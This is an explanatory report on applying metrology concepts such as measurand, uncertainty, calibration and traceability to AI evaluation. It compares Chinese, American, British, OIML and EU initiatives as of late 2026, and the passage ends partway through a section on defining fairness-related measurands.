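# Measurement and Metrology Standards for AI Systems

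## What measurement science means by measurable, comparable and traceable

Metrology is the science of measurement, including units, references, calibration and the uncertainty of results. For most of its history, metrologists have applied it to physical and chemical quantities such as mass, time or the amount of cholesterol in blood. Governments now want AI systems to be fair, honest, safe or reliable, and they want different laboratories to test for these properties and get results that others can repeat and compare. In May 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation and National Development and Reform Commission released a guideline for building the capacity to make such measurements, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026). Measurement institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere are working on the same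 problem.

A Chinese summary of the guideline, Huanqiu's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* ("Two departments lay out AI metrology capacity building"), gives the goal as making the performance of AI technology measurable, comparable and traceable. Metrologists use all three words more narrowly than other people do, and "traceable" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Weighing an object is a simple example of what the three words mean in metrology.

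### From the kilogram to the cheese counter

Before measuring something, people have to decide which quantity they want to measure. OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), the field's standard glossary, calls this the measurand, the "quantity intended to be measured". OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, is one of eight bodies that maintain the glossary through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). When a shop sells cheese, "the mass of the cheese" is an incomplete definition of the measurand because it doesn't specify whether to count the rind, the paper, or the water that evaporates between morning and the sale. A definition may also need to specify conditions such as temperature. In the glossary's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. If the workshop is at 23 °C, the rod's length there differs from the measurand,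 and the metrologist has to correct for the difference.

Every definition of a quantity leaves some details open, and these set a minimum uncertainty for any measurement of it. Metrologists call this minimum definitional uncertainty. For example, if the definition of a product's weight doesn't say whether to include its 3 g paper wrapping, two honest shopkeepers can report weights that differ by 3 g, and a better scale won't remove the difference.

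A chain of comparisons links the shop's scale to the definition of the kilogram. Until 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the kilogram. Now fundamental constants define all the units of the International System (SI), a change that ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft of the glossary's next edition, takes into account. A national metrology institute, the body that keeps a country's measurement references, holds a physical 1 kg standard. A calibration laboratory compares its reference weight with that standard, then uses the reference weight to calibrate the working weight that a service engineer puts on the shop's scale. In the table, the 3 µg (0.003 mg) for the national standard is an example value from the 2012 glossary, and the other figures are merely plausible.

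| Link in the chain | Uncertainty this comparison adds | Standard uncertainty so far |
|---|---|---|
| National 1 kg standard | – | 0.003 mg |
| Laboratory's reference weight | 0.03 mg | 0.0301 mg |
| Engineer's working weight | 2 mg | 2.0002 mg |
| Shop scale | 500 mg | 500.004 mg |

Each row's total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the previous total and the new contribution, which is correct when the contributions are independent. The total can therefore only grow from one row to the next. Here nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last link, so a national standard ten times better would make almost no difference to the customer.

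What the engineer does at the shop is a calibration, and it has two steps. With the 1 kg weight on the pan the display shows 1,002 g, so near one kilogram the scale reads 2 g high. The engineer then turns that relation into a rule for using the scale: subtract 2 g. Nothing in the scale has changed. Turning a screw until the display shows 1,000 g would be an adjustment, after which the scale would normally need calibrating again. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of calibration, but they mean the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, which is a separate idea.)

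With the cheese on the scale, the display shows 1,004 g. This number is only an indication. The measurement result is the corrected value together with its uncertainty, here 1,002 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 g. Doubling the standard uncertainty gives the more familiar form, 1,002 g ± 1 g, a range that should contain the cheese's mass about 95% of the time.

OIML's glossary defines measurement uncertainty as a non-negative parameter that characterises the spread of the values attributed to the measurand, given the information used. The minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to replace this definition with "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds favoured the new wording and half wanted more justification for it. The working group in charge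 of the glossary kept the old definition in the draft that then went to a vote.

A result has metrological traceability when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a stated reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. Two results are metrologically comparable when they concern the same kind of quantity and trace back to the same reference. They need not be similar in size. The distance from Paris to London is comparable with the distance from the Earth to the Moon because both trace to the metre.

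Whether two results agree is a separate question, which the glossary covers under the term compatibility. Suppose the customer weighs the cheese again at home, on another calibrated scale with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 g, and gets 1,000 g. The two results differ by 2 g, and the standard uncertainty of that difference is about 0.7 g. If compatible results must differ by no more than twice that uncertainty, or 1.4 g, these two are not compatible. Two possible explanations are that somebody understated an uncertainty or that the cheese changed on the way home.

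A block of metal can carry a known mass from place to place. For cholesterol measurements, a hospital laboratory can use a reference material made of human serum that is homogeneous and stable enough for the purpose. If an authoritative body has issued a certificate giving the serum's cholesterol concentration, with its uncertainty and traceability, the serum is a certified reference material and the laboratory can calibrate with it. The laboratory can also run serum without an assigned value every morning to check whether its readings are stable, but this cannot reveal that every reading is 10% too high. A fixed set of test questions for AI systems often resembles serum without an assigned value, because rerunning it can show that a procedure is stable but not whether its scores are right.

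Certified serum can also cause errors if it behaves differently from patients' blood. If two analysers agree on patients' samples but disagree on the processed serum, calibrating both with the serum would introduce an error. Chemists have to show that each material is free of this problem, a property called commutability. Designers of AI tests have much the same worry when their tidy questions differ from what users type.

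### Two kinds of standard and two kinds of trace

In English, "standard" can mean either an engineer's brass weight or a printed specification. French calls the weight an *étalon* and the document a *norme*, and OIML's glossary covers only the *étalon*. Here, a measurement standard is a realisation of a quantity with a stated value and uncertainty, and a documentary standard is an agreed written specification.

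Weighing needs both written standards and physical ones. EURAMET, the European association of national metrology institutes, publishes a guide to calibrating weighing instruments that many accreditation bodies treat as mandatory. The guide explains how to use a calibrated weight, but a technician can't apply it without one. News about "AI standards" nearly always concerns documents. For instance, China has a guide to standardization in the AI industry, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published in English. It covers how to write, apply and internationalise documentary standards. A laboratory can follow a documentary standard exactly and still lack a reference of known value to check its test against.

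"Traceable" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a chain of calibrations or to a trail of records, such as where a sample came from, who handled it, and which version of a document was in force. The glossary's entry on metrological traceability notes the second use, where the "trace" is an item's history, and recommends the full term "metrological traceability" wherever confusion is possible. This report uses "record traceability" for the second sense.

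The Chinese wording does not settle whether "traceable" refers to records or to a calibration chain. Huanqiu's summary uses 可追溯 (*kě zhuīsù*), "able to be traced back", the usual word for following a batch of food or a decision through its records. Chinese metrologists generally call the calibration chain 溯源 (*sùyuán*), "tracing to the source". The choice of word suggests records, but this is weak evidence because a summary for the general public would use the more common word. The summary also refers to measurement standard devices and to datasets with the highest metrological characteristics, which make most sense as the top of a calibration chain. Quite possibly the word covers both meanings here.

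Records can support metrological traceability in practice. *Provenance information in metrological traceability* (White, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a national institute that maintains a primary standard and a control standard of similar quality. On two occasions, a substantial time apart, staff measure the same object with both standards and file all four results. If the primary standard has drifted, the two standards should no longer agree as they did before. The filed results therefore support the claim that the first link of the calibration chain is still sound. White and colleagues want such records to accompany calibration certificates, because a laboratory further down the chain usually cannot see what happened further up. Digital calibration certificates, which BIPM's *Metrology in the Digital Age* (2025) presents as machine-readable and tamper-proof, serve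 a similar purpose.

Records help to verify a chain of calibrations, but they cannot replace one. Suppose two laboratories test the same chatbot for dangerous medical advice, and one reports a rate of 3% and the other 5%. Both have logged every question and answer, the model version and the grader's decisions. An auditor can reproduce both numbers exactly from the logs and may even find out why they differ. Perhaps one laboratory used doctors as graders and the other used a second AI model. But the auditor cannot tell from the logs which number is nearer the truth, or whether the chatbot meets a limit of 4%. For that, both tests would have to connect to a common reference. If a regulation requires only "traceability", a company can submit excellent logs, and both the company and the regulator may wrongly believe that the results are comparable.

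Even specialists shift between the two senses of "traceable". *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes developers' inability to demonstrate provenance across the data and processing life cycle as a problem. Its next sentence proposes applying to this problem the institutes' expertise in tracing measurements to a primary standard. Better records would fill the gap in provenance, but they would not supply a primary standard for AI behaviour, which someone would still have to make.

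According to OIML's glossary, metrological traceability does not guarantee that the measurement uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that no mistakes were made. The shop's scale could be traceable and still have too large an uncertainty for weighing saffron.

### Who does what

A customer buying cheese by weight relies on several institutions, which officials together call a national quality infrastructure. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an intergovernmental body near Paris, is at the top. A General Conference of governments (CGPM) decides on its work. BIPM's *The 28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) records that one of the resolutions at the latest meeting, in October 2026, concerned the digital transformation of the world's metrology system. National metrology institutes maintain each country's standards and pass the units on to laboratories and industry.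 The best known are NIST in the United States, NPL in Britain and PTB in Germany. The institutes accept each other's calibrations, after peer review, under a mutual recognition arrangement.

OIML deals with measurements regulated by law, such as those made by shop scales. It writes model regulations that set out what an instrument must achieve and how to check it, and its member states agree to implement them as far as they can. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish documentary standards on nearly everything else, including ISO/IEC 17025, which defines competence for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation bodies regularly send independent assessors to check whether laboratories meet that standard, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) links these bodies so that one country's accreditation is recognized in another.

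Conformity assessment comes last. It means showing, by testing, inspection, audit or certification, that a product meets specified requirements. The engineer found by calibration that the scale reads 2 g high, but whether 2 g is acceptable depends on the limit in the regulation and on a rule for borderline cases when the reading itself is uncertain. OIML's glossary also distinguishes verification, which is objective evidence that an item fulfils its requirements, from validation, which is verification where the requirements are also adequate for the intended use. If a chatbot passed every item on a checklist that had little to do with its users' safety, it would be verified but not validated.

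For AI, this division of labour is only partly in place. NPL sees the institutes as suppliers of test methods, standard datasets and ways of quantifying uncertainty, and as independent testers with no product to sell. It expects dedicated organisations, or regulators who know the relevant field, to handle continuing conformity assessment of AI algorithms. It also concedes that most institutes lack in-house expertise on the social side of AI and have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies. This seems a fair account of what physicists and statisticians can offer, but it leaves open who has the authority to decide what "fair" or "harmful" should mean in a test.

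### An AI evaluation beside a weighing

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives a system a set of inputs, scores each output by some rule, and combines the scores into a summary. The inputs may be questions, conversations or whole tasks, and the outputs may be scored against an answer key, by a person or by another model. If graders judge 15 of a chatbot's 500 answers about medicines to be dangerous, the summary is a 3% rate of dangerous answers.

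This test matches the cheese counter reasonably well. The chatbot takes the place of the cheese, and the questions, running instructions and graders together take the place of the scale, but nothing corresponds to the engineer's weight. Calibrating the test would require something like a chatbot whose rate of dangerous answers everyone already accepts, say 2.0%, so that a tester could run it through and see whether the test reads high. Most tests of this kind have no such reference. According to OIML's glossary, measurement presupposes a description of the quantity that suits the intended use, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system. Many AI evaluations have the procedure and part of the description but lack the calibrated system. In some other fields the reference is a convention, as with the International Units that the World Health Organization assigns to certain vaccines.

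The difficulty is smaller when an AI system is itself the measuring instrument. NPL has joined European projects on software that reads heart traces and mammograms or processes signals from wearable sensors. The quantity or condition being measured is in the patient, and other methods can often establish it independently. Honesty and fairness, by contrast, are properties of the AI system's own behaviour, and there is no second instrument to check them.

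Such an evaluation differs from weighing in several ways, the first being that harm has no unit like the kilogram. A grader who labels an answer "dangerous" is assigning it to a category, which the 2012 glossary classes as a nominal property, and measurement does not apply to nominal properties. Counting does qualify as measurement, so the 3% is a quantity. It is a ratio, with what ISO/IEC's draft calls "the unit one". Sharing that unit does not make two results comparable, because 3% of one set of questions and 3% of another are fractions of different things.

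Ratings have a worse problem because they have no unit. A helpfulness score from one to five is an ordinal quantity, like a patient's pain on a scale from zero to five. Scores can be ranked, but their differences and ratios have no physical meaning, so a system that scores 4 is not twice as helpful as one that scores 2. The draft edition adds a chapter on nominal properties, most of it adapted from clinical laboratories, with its own terms for uncertainty and traceability when the outcome is a category. These terms may suit AI testing better than the vocabulary of mass and length. At a workshop in November 2025, the JCGM's uncertainty experts singled out uncertainty in AI classification as relevant to their work, along with the lack of shared terminology between metrologists and AI researchers.

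A chatbot also differs from a scale in the range of inputs it accepts. A few weights are enough to check a scale over its whole range, and where an object sits on the pan hardly matters. A chatbot accepts any text, so five hundred test questions are a tiny sample of what people might ask, and someone chose them. Choosing different questions can change which quantity the test estimates, as well as how precise the estimate is.

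The outputs also vary, because many systems pick their words partly at random. The same question can draw a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. This variation is a property of the chatbot being measured, whereas scatter in a scale's repeated readings comes mostly from the instrument. In metrology, when a definition leaves a wide set of true values, the measured value estimates their average. A tester therefore has to say whether the measurand is the rate of dangerous answers over many repetitions or the chance of at least one in, say, ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is about 26%.

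Developers also replace their systems often, and sometimes change the instructions or filters around a model without changing its name. A result from March may describe a product that no longer exists in June. Cheese also changes, but slowly and in a known direction. For AI systems, the definition of the measurand should include the version and the date, which makes good records valuable.

A test can change what it measures, for instance when its questions leak into the training data for the next version of an AI system. Similarly, a voltmeter draws current and so lowers the battery voltage it is reading. An electrician can calculate the original voltage from the reading and the internal resistances of the battery and the meter, but there is no such formula for correcting test scores after questions leak.

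The deepest difference is that a buyer and seller who disagree about the weight of the cheese still agree about what mass is, whereas doctors, patients and lawyers can read the same 500 answers and disagree, with good reasons, about which are dangerous. If a strict reading of "dangerous" gives 25 such answers and a lenient one gives 10, the rate is anywhere between 2% and 5%, even before accounting for sampling. This is definitional uncertainty again, like the paper around the cheese, and asking 50,000 questions instead of 500 would not reduce it.

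## What national guidance asks for

China's *Guidelines for AI Metrology System and Capability Building (2026 Edition)* is a plan for building some of the references that AI testing lacks. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which is responsible for metrology and product quality, issued it with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planner. SAMR told reporters about the guideline on 28 May 2026; according to Economic Information Daily, the two bodies had issued it "recently". The details here come from SAMR's press summaries and from commentaries, not from the full text, so the guideline may cover topics that the summaries omit.

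### Six parts and fourteen sectors

The summaries give little more than the names of the guideline's six parts. Wei Wei and Zeng Zheng discussed each part in a July 2026 commentary for the *China Economic Times*. The right-hand column below gives their interpretation, which may go beyond the official wording.

| Part of the guideline | What Wei and Zeng take it to involve |
|---|---|
| Foundational support | Measurement standards, reference materials, reference and test datasets, and the calibration chains below them |
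| General technologies | Computing power, data quality, training costs, energy use |
| Core technologies | A model's comprehension and reasoning, the quality of its output, the reliability of its decisions |
| Technical specifications | Written procedures for evaluating large models, calibrating smart sensors and testing reliability and safety, with rules for stating uncertainty |
| Metrology services | Calibration, testing and certification by institutes, universities and companies |
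| AI-enabled metrology | AI that collects readings, spots anomalies and helps to calibrate instruments |

Measurement uncertainty appears only in the commentators' column. It is missing from both the official summary that Huanqiu carried and Tang's (2026) English summary in *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities*. A metrologist would regard a test score without an uncertainty as incomplete.

The official summary is more concrete about data, listing datasets with the highest metrological characteristics, standard reference datasets and test datasets. It doesn't define these terms, but they may correspond to the national kilogram, a laboratory's reference weights and the weights an engineer carries. SAMR also plans a secure way to share such datasets between industries that now keep their data to themselves.

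According to the same summary, these datasets should be used both to train and to evaluate algorithms. Testing an algorithm on data it was trained on can inflate its score. Suppose a program reads 90% of unfamiliar X-rays correctly, but 30% of the test images were also in its training data, and it gets all of those right. It will score 93% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 100%), but the extra three points don't reflect better performance on new patients. Physical metrology offers little practice in guarding against this, because a shop scale can't store the correct reading for an engineer's test weight. The maintainers of the Chinese datasets will have to keep training and test data separate.

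The guideline also provides for national research centres and for "measurement standard devices" in which China holds the intellectual property. Together with the datasets, these should cover algorithms, computing efficiency and data quality. Computing efficiency is the easiest for a traditional institute, since energy and time have SI units and laboratories already have calibrated meters for both. Even there, the definition of the measurand can affect the result more than meter error does. If a data centre uses 2 kWh to answer 1,000 requests, the 2 kWh may be accurate to within 1%, but a laboratory whose requests call for answers twice as long could easily get a figure nearly twice as high for the same machines.

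To address the "black box" problem, SAMR proposes research on monitoring and characterising the internal states of AI systems, meaning what happens inside a running model rather than what it outputs. Economic Daily compared the result to a dashboard that would make AI transparent. This goes further than the official summary, which presents the work as a research problem. A car's speedometer is useful because its maker has checked it against known speeds, and a gauge for a model's internal states would need a similar check.

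The summaries name three of the 14 sectors: manufacturing, healthcare and transport. They single out only one quantity, the reliability of AI diagnostic algorithms. This is a sensible place to start, because a biopsy or a later scan can often show independently whether the patient was ill.

The guideline does not seem to give companies new duties. The summaries mention no obligations for AI developers and no penalties. They describe work for SAMR and the institutes, starting with a group of AI metrology centres and pilot projects in healthcare and market supervision. In July, Wei and Zeng still thought the plan's success would depend on turning its general directions into lists of tasks, each with a lead organisation and a deadline.

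### How far it reaches into values

The summaries list three qualities that the new measurement standards should cover: 可靠 (*kěkào*), 安全 (*ānquán*) and 可信 (*kěxìn*). Tang translates them as "reliable, secure and credible", but they could equally be "reliable, safe and trustworthy". The translation of 安全 affects test design, because testing whether a system is secure means trying to break into it, while testing whether it is safe means looking for dangerous advice. The summaries do not mention ethics, fairness or value alignment (making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human values).

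Reliability is the easiest of the three to quantify, for example as the share of tasks a system completes without failure under stated conditions. To quantify safety, someone must first list the harms that count. Trustworthiness is harder still, because it depends partly on how much evidence a person has about a system and what that person wants to rely on it for. The guideline therefore does address values, but mostly those that engineers already have methods for measuring.

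Wei and Zeng expect the guideline to help move AI governance from relying on principles to relying on indicators, and from dealing with problems afterwards to managing the whole process. Regulators could then use measurements in compliance reviews and in deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. But the examples Wei and Zeng give of problems regulators now miss are inflated performance claims, unreliable algorithms and defective data. These are mainly technical faults, and measuring them wouldn't settle what counts as fair treatment or an honest answer.

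In April 2026, ten Chinese government departments issued a trial guideline on reviewing the ethics of AI technology. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers should concentrate on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, and should examine matters such as how developers select training data. Both guidelines address trustworthiness, but fairness appears only in the summary of the ethics guideline.

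A subcommittee of China's national science and technology ethics committee drew up an ethics guide for AI research in medical imaging, and the science ministry published it on 27 August. Liu (2026) reports in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* that the guide contains both principles, such as human well-being and fairness, and tests. Under the guide, algorithms should reach appropriate levels of sensitivity (the share of ill patients they detect) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear). Developers should repeat their tests and check that the results hold on other scanners, in other hospitals and for other groups of patients. They should also look for bias and correct it at each stage from data collection to evaluation.

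Suppose a program for finding lung tumours detects 184 of 200 at one hospital (a sensitivity of 92%) and 170 of 200 at another (85%). The gap of 7 percentage points has a standard uncertainty of about 3 points, so it is probably not due to chance. A metrologist can report that, but whether the gap is unfair also depends on factors such as whether the second hospital has older scanners or sees smaller tumours, and on how large a difference doctors and patients will accept. Liu's account of the guide gives no figure for an "appropriate" level.

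Keeping metrology and ethics work separate has some merit, because metrologists have no special authority to decide what is fair and ethics committees have no laboratories. But somebody has to turn "fairness" into a quantity that a laboratory can test, and the public summaries don't make clear who in China has that job.

### What China had done by December

The work SAMR announced in the following months is mostly organisation and documents. In June it approved a national technical committee on standard reference data, which China Central Television described as the "standard weights" of the world of data. The committee's fields include AI, quantum technology, materials and health. The broadcaster also acknowledged that China still lags far behind developed countries in this area. It didn't link the committee to the AI guideline in its report, but the committee's subject is close to that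 of the planned datasets.

In November SAMR and the industry ministry named ten major metrology projects, one for each of ten fields including AI. The announcement, as reported by China Central Television, doesn't specify what the AI project will measure. SAMR also approved a guidance document with performance indicators and a uniform test method for the computing clusters that train and run large models. Yicai, a business news service, relayed a description of the document as the first of its kind in China. The test method bears on the problem of the 1,000 requests, since two laboratories that follow it should at least load the machines in the same way. However, the document is a documentary standard and covers the hardware rather than the behaviour of the models.

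The market for AI measurement services is small. GRG Metrology & Test, a listed Chinese company, told investors in October that it was already evaluating datasets, algorithms, large models and robots. According to National Business Daily, it also said that this business was still small and at an early stage. No one seems to have publicly announced an approved AI metrology centre yet.

AI-enabled metrology, the sixth part of the guideline, has more results so far. At an exhibition in Hefei in November, a humanoid robot from the Jiangsu provincial metrology institute tested pressure gauges, Beijing News reported. It picked up each gauge, mounted it, took the readings, judged the result and issued a certificate. Zheng Shengqing, who heads the institute's thermal engineering department, said the robot was three to five times as efficient as a person. Testing gauges is useful, but it is easier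 than measuring the robot's own reliability, because a gauge measures a defined quantity and can be compared with a pressure standard.

Zheng added that every step the robot takes leaves a trace and is 可追溯, the word for "traceable" in the guideline's slogan. Here it plainly means record traceability. Wei and Zeng also repeat the slogan, but when they discuss the guideline's first part they switch to 溯源, the metrologists' term for the calibration chain, and describe a system, so far only planned, for passing values down from national references. This makes it more likely that the planners mean both kinds of traceability.

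### The American approach

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, contains a much shorter set of instructions on measurement. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to publish guidance to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own work. NIST and CAISI were also to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. CAISI was to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare experience. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department changed its name and mission.

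CAISI has concentrated on what evaluators do not yet know. The December 2025 post *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* notes that many evaluators don't state precisely what they have measured, and lists open questions. Some concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Others concern whether test results carry over to real use, how to compare systems, and how to analyse and report results without overstating them.

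These questions come before the choice of a reference dataset. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of the questions in a medical examination correctly. An institute could certify the answer key, keep the questions secret and state the uncertainty, and so measure the chatbot's examination performance very well. The score might still be a poor guide to the quality of the chatbot's advice to a frightened patient who leaves out the most important symptom. A country that builds its reference datasets first may end up with a very precise standard for the wrong quantity. But if it waits until the open questions are settled, it will have no common references in the meantime, and companies will go on choosing their own tests.

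NIST has published documents on some of the steps: AI 200-2 bears on defining the quantity, AI 800-2 on benchmark tests and AI 800-3 on statistical uncertainty. It also runs an online Metrology Center, a catalogue of metrics, methods and tools to which outsiders can submit entries. The catalogue links each method to stages in a system's life and to the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. NIST states that listing a method does not mean it has endorsed or validated it, so a company that finds several ways to test its chatbot there will have to choose between them itself.

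The framework's characteristics include safety, privacy, transparency and fairness with harmful bias managed, so the American list, as written, covers more values than the Chinese metrology summaries do. But the list can be revised for political reasons. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It also proposed that the government buy large language models only from developers who ensure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Objectivity in this sense is as much a value requirement as fairness, and testing it poses the same difficulty of deciding which answers count as biased.

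CAISI has already measured something similar, because the Action Plan also asked for evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party positions. In September 2025 it reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. That ratio applies to the narratives and American models CAISI chose. A Chinese institute could count how often models repeat false American narratives just as carefully, and both counts could be correct without measuring political bias in general.

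### Britain, Switzerland and the law of weights and measures

Britain has placed its Centre for AI Measurement inside the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). A separate government body, the AI Security Institute, tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. NPL's interest is wider, and the position paper in which it argues for a leading role mentions healthcare, finance, environmental monitoring, manufacturing and transport. These overlap with the sectors China chose. NPL says its purpose is to build confidence in AI through measurement. Systems should have to earn that confidence, so a measurement centre must also be willing to publish results that lower it.

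Legal metrology, which covers measurements that the law regulates, considers AI as part of a measuring instrument. Some supermarket scales now use a camera and image recognition to identify the fruit being weighed. If a customer buys half a kilogram of apples at €2 a kilogram and the scale identifies them as a variety that sells for €6 a kilogram, the customer pays €3 instead of €1, even though the measured mass is correct. An inspector checking only the weighing, with reference weights, would not find the fault. A regulator has to decide whether recognising the fruit is part of the measurement and, if so, what error rate is acceptable.

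Updates are another difficulty. Regulators commonly approve one model of an instrument and expect every unit on sale to match it, but a scale that kept learning in the shop would gradually stop matching the approved model. Regulators need agreed terms to write a rule about this. OIML's *Fundamental vocabulary in artificial intelligence and machine learning* refers them to ISO/IEC 22989, which defines many terms, including continuous learning, the further training of a system while it is in operation. The vocabulary also refers them to ISO/IEC 29119-11, which covers assessment metrics for the stages of an AI system's life. It presents both standards as fundamental for conformity assessment and legal metrology, and cites their recognition by the AIQI Consortium, a group concerned with quality infrastructure for AI.

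METAS, the Swiss metrology institute, keeps the national measurement standards and oversees regulated instruments such as scales and electricity meters. It therefore has to deal with both AI inside instruments and the measurement of AI. OIML and METAS have little need to define honesty, and their experience will help most where an AI system reports something that other instruments can check.

### Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act

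The European Union's AI Act puts metrology into binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its second paragraph requires the European Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies for accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. The Commission must do this in cooperation with stakeholders and organisations "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities".

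The Commission's duty is to encourage, and the paragraph names no institute and sets no deadline or budget. It gives national metrology institutes a reason to take part, since the regulators who apply the law will eventually need agreed ways of measuring what it requires. The word "appropriate" also leaves open how much error is acceptable, as it does in the Chinese guide on medical imaging. Among 10,000 people with a disease, a program with 90% sensitivity misses 1,000 and one with 95% misses 500. Better measurement would make both figures more certain, but someone would still have to decide how many missed patients are too many.

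### The case for national references, and the worries

Buyers have the most obvious need for national references. Wei and Zeng complain that suppliers offer parameter counts, leaderboard positions and demonstrations instead of evidence that a product works in practice, and that customers are afraid to use AI or don't know how to choose. A hospital might compare two programs whose makers report 96% and 93% accuracy, each on its own collection of images. The second may well be better if its maker used harder images. An independent dataset would let the hospital compare both on the same images, and would also help small companies that can't afford to build their own.

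Chinese officials openly treat metrology as part of industrial policy. NDRC's name is on the guideline, and the devices must have Chinese intellectual property. China Central Television mentioned foreign technology embargoes in its report on the ten projects. Chinese laboratories also have their own reasons for wanting domestic instruments. Around 2008, the founders of Guoyi Quantum, an instrument maker in Hefei, belonged to a research group that wanted to buy a spectrometer. Wu Junfeng of Guoyi Quantum told Beijing News that a foreign supplier quoted the group 6 million yuan, then raised the price to 10 million once the group had found the money. The group began developing its own, and in 2025 the company won more than 80% by value of the contracts for such spectrometers in China's public tenders.

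None of this makes a measurement wrong. Germany's first national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, opened in 1887 with support from the industrialist Werner von Siemens, who expected it to benefit German industry, and its measurements were good. Outsiders can check a kilogram whatever its makers' motives. National interest can affect an AI test through the choice of questions. Suppose one model answers 90% of Chinese questions and 80% of English ones correctly, while another does the reverse. If 80% of the test questions are Chinese, the first model scores 88% and the second 82%. If 80% are English, the scores are reversed. Both tests could be designed honestly and suit their own country's users, but a minister could cite either as proof that the domestic model is better.

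Countries' AI tests could diverge because test datasets are hard to share. Two countries can compare their kilograms by sending a weight back and forth, but an institute has to keep its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. The more closely each country guards its best datasets, the harder it will be for others to check whether the tests agree.

There are signs of both cooperation and rivalry. Wei and Zeng want Chinese specifications to fit international rules so that other countries will recognise Chinese results, and in the same sentence they want support for China in the "competition" over standards. The American Action Plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. SAMR said on 24 November that the EU had adopted an international standard on AI data quality whose drafting China had led. According to Economic Daily, China has also published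 15 of its national AI standards in other languages, including English, Khmer and Lao, and plans more work on a further 78. These are all written specifications, and countries that share a document about data quality can still use different test data and reach different results.

A split seems least likely for computing efficiency, where the quantities have units and most buyers want the same thing. It is much more likely for political bias or harmful content, where governments disagree about substance as well as method. On those topics, metrology institutes can probably do no more than get each country to state exactly what its test counts.

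The table compares the main initiatives as of early December 2026. The Chinese entries on objects and values follow the official summaries.

| Initiative and issuer | Legal force | Object measured | Treatment of values | Delivered by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI metrology guideline (SAMR and NDRC, China) | Guidance, with no company duties in the summaries | Algorithms, computing efficiency, data quality, internal states | Reliability, safety, trustworthiness; no mention of ethics or value alignment | The plan; related work includes a reference-data committee, an AI project in name and a test method for computing clusters |
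| AI Action Plan and measurement agenda (White House, NIST and CAISI, US) | Instructions to agencies; NIST's framework is voluntary | AI models and systems, including their performance and security | Fairness and other characteristics in NIST's framework; "objective" models in government purchasing | List of open questions, guidance documents, catalogue of methods, evaluations of particular models |
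| Centre for AI Measurement (NPL, Britain) | None of its own | AI across healthcare, finance, industry and other fields | Confidence in AI; NPL admits that institutes lack social expertise | The centre and a position paper |
| AI vocabulary (OIML) | Reference for regulators | AI in conformity assessment and legal metrology | Outside its subject | Shared terms, drawn from ISO/IEC documents |
| Article 15(2) of the AI Act (EU) | Binding law, but only a duty on the Commission to encourage | Accuracy, robustness and other performance of high-risk systems | Leaves "appropriate" levels to be settled elsewhere | The legal mandate |

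## Turning a value requirement into a defined quantity

The national plans name qualities such as reliability, trustworthiness and fairness, but a laboratory can't test a quality that has only been named. A demand like "the system must be fair" is a value requirement, which states what is good or right without saying how to test it. Turning it into a measurand takes a series of decisions. Metrologists have little practice with some of these decisions because people don't campaign for competing definitions of physical quantities such as mass.

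Social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as ideology, democracy and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating a chatbot is the same kind of measurement problem. Their framework, adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, has four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition, the instruments and the resulting measurements.

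### From a broad concept to observed cases

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Suppose a company has to show how much of it a chatbot produces.

The team starts with the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by demeaning text about any group. This is far too broad to test, and people's ideas of it conflict.

Next the team narrows the concept to an agreed definition, which Wallach and colleagues call the systematized concept. The definition might cover text that dehumanizes women, people over 40 or people with disabilities, or that threatens their sense of security or dignity. Careful readers could still disagree about what threatens someone's dignity, so the definition has to refer to features they can identify in the text. Research in sociolinguistics and social psychology suggests five patterns: equating a group with an animal, calling for its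 members to be treated like animals, equating it with an object, giving it the qualities of an object, and equating it with a disease.

The third step is to define indicators, the variables that the test will record. In this example, each indicator is the number of times one of the five patterns occurs in an answer, and the team adds the five counts together. An answer that compares older people to animals twice and to a disease once scores 3. Adding the counts involves a judgement that all the patterns are equally bad, so two mild insults count for more than one vile one.

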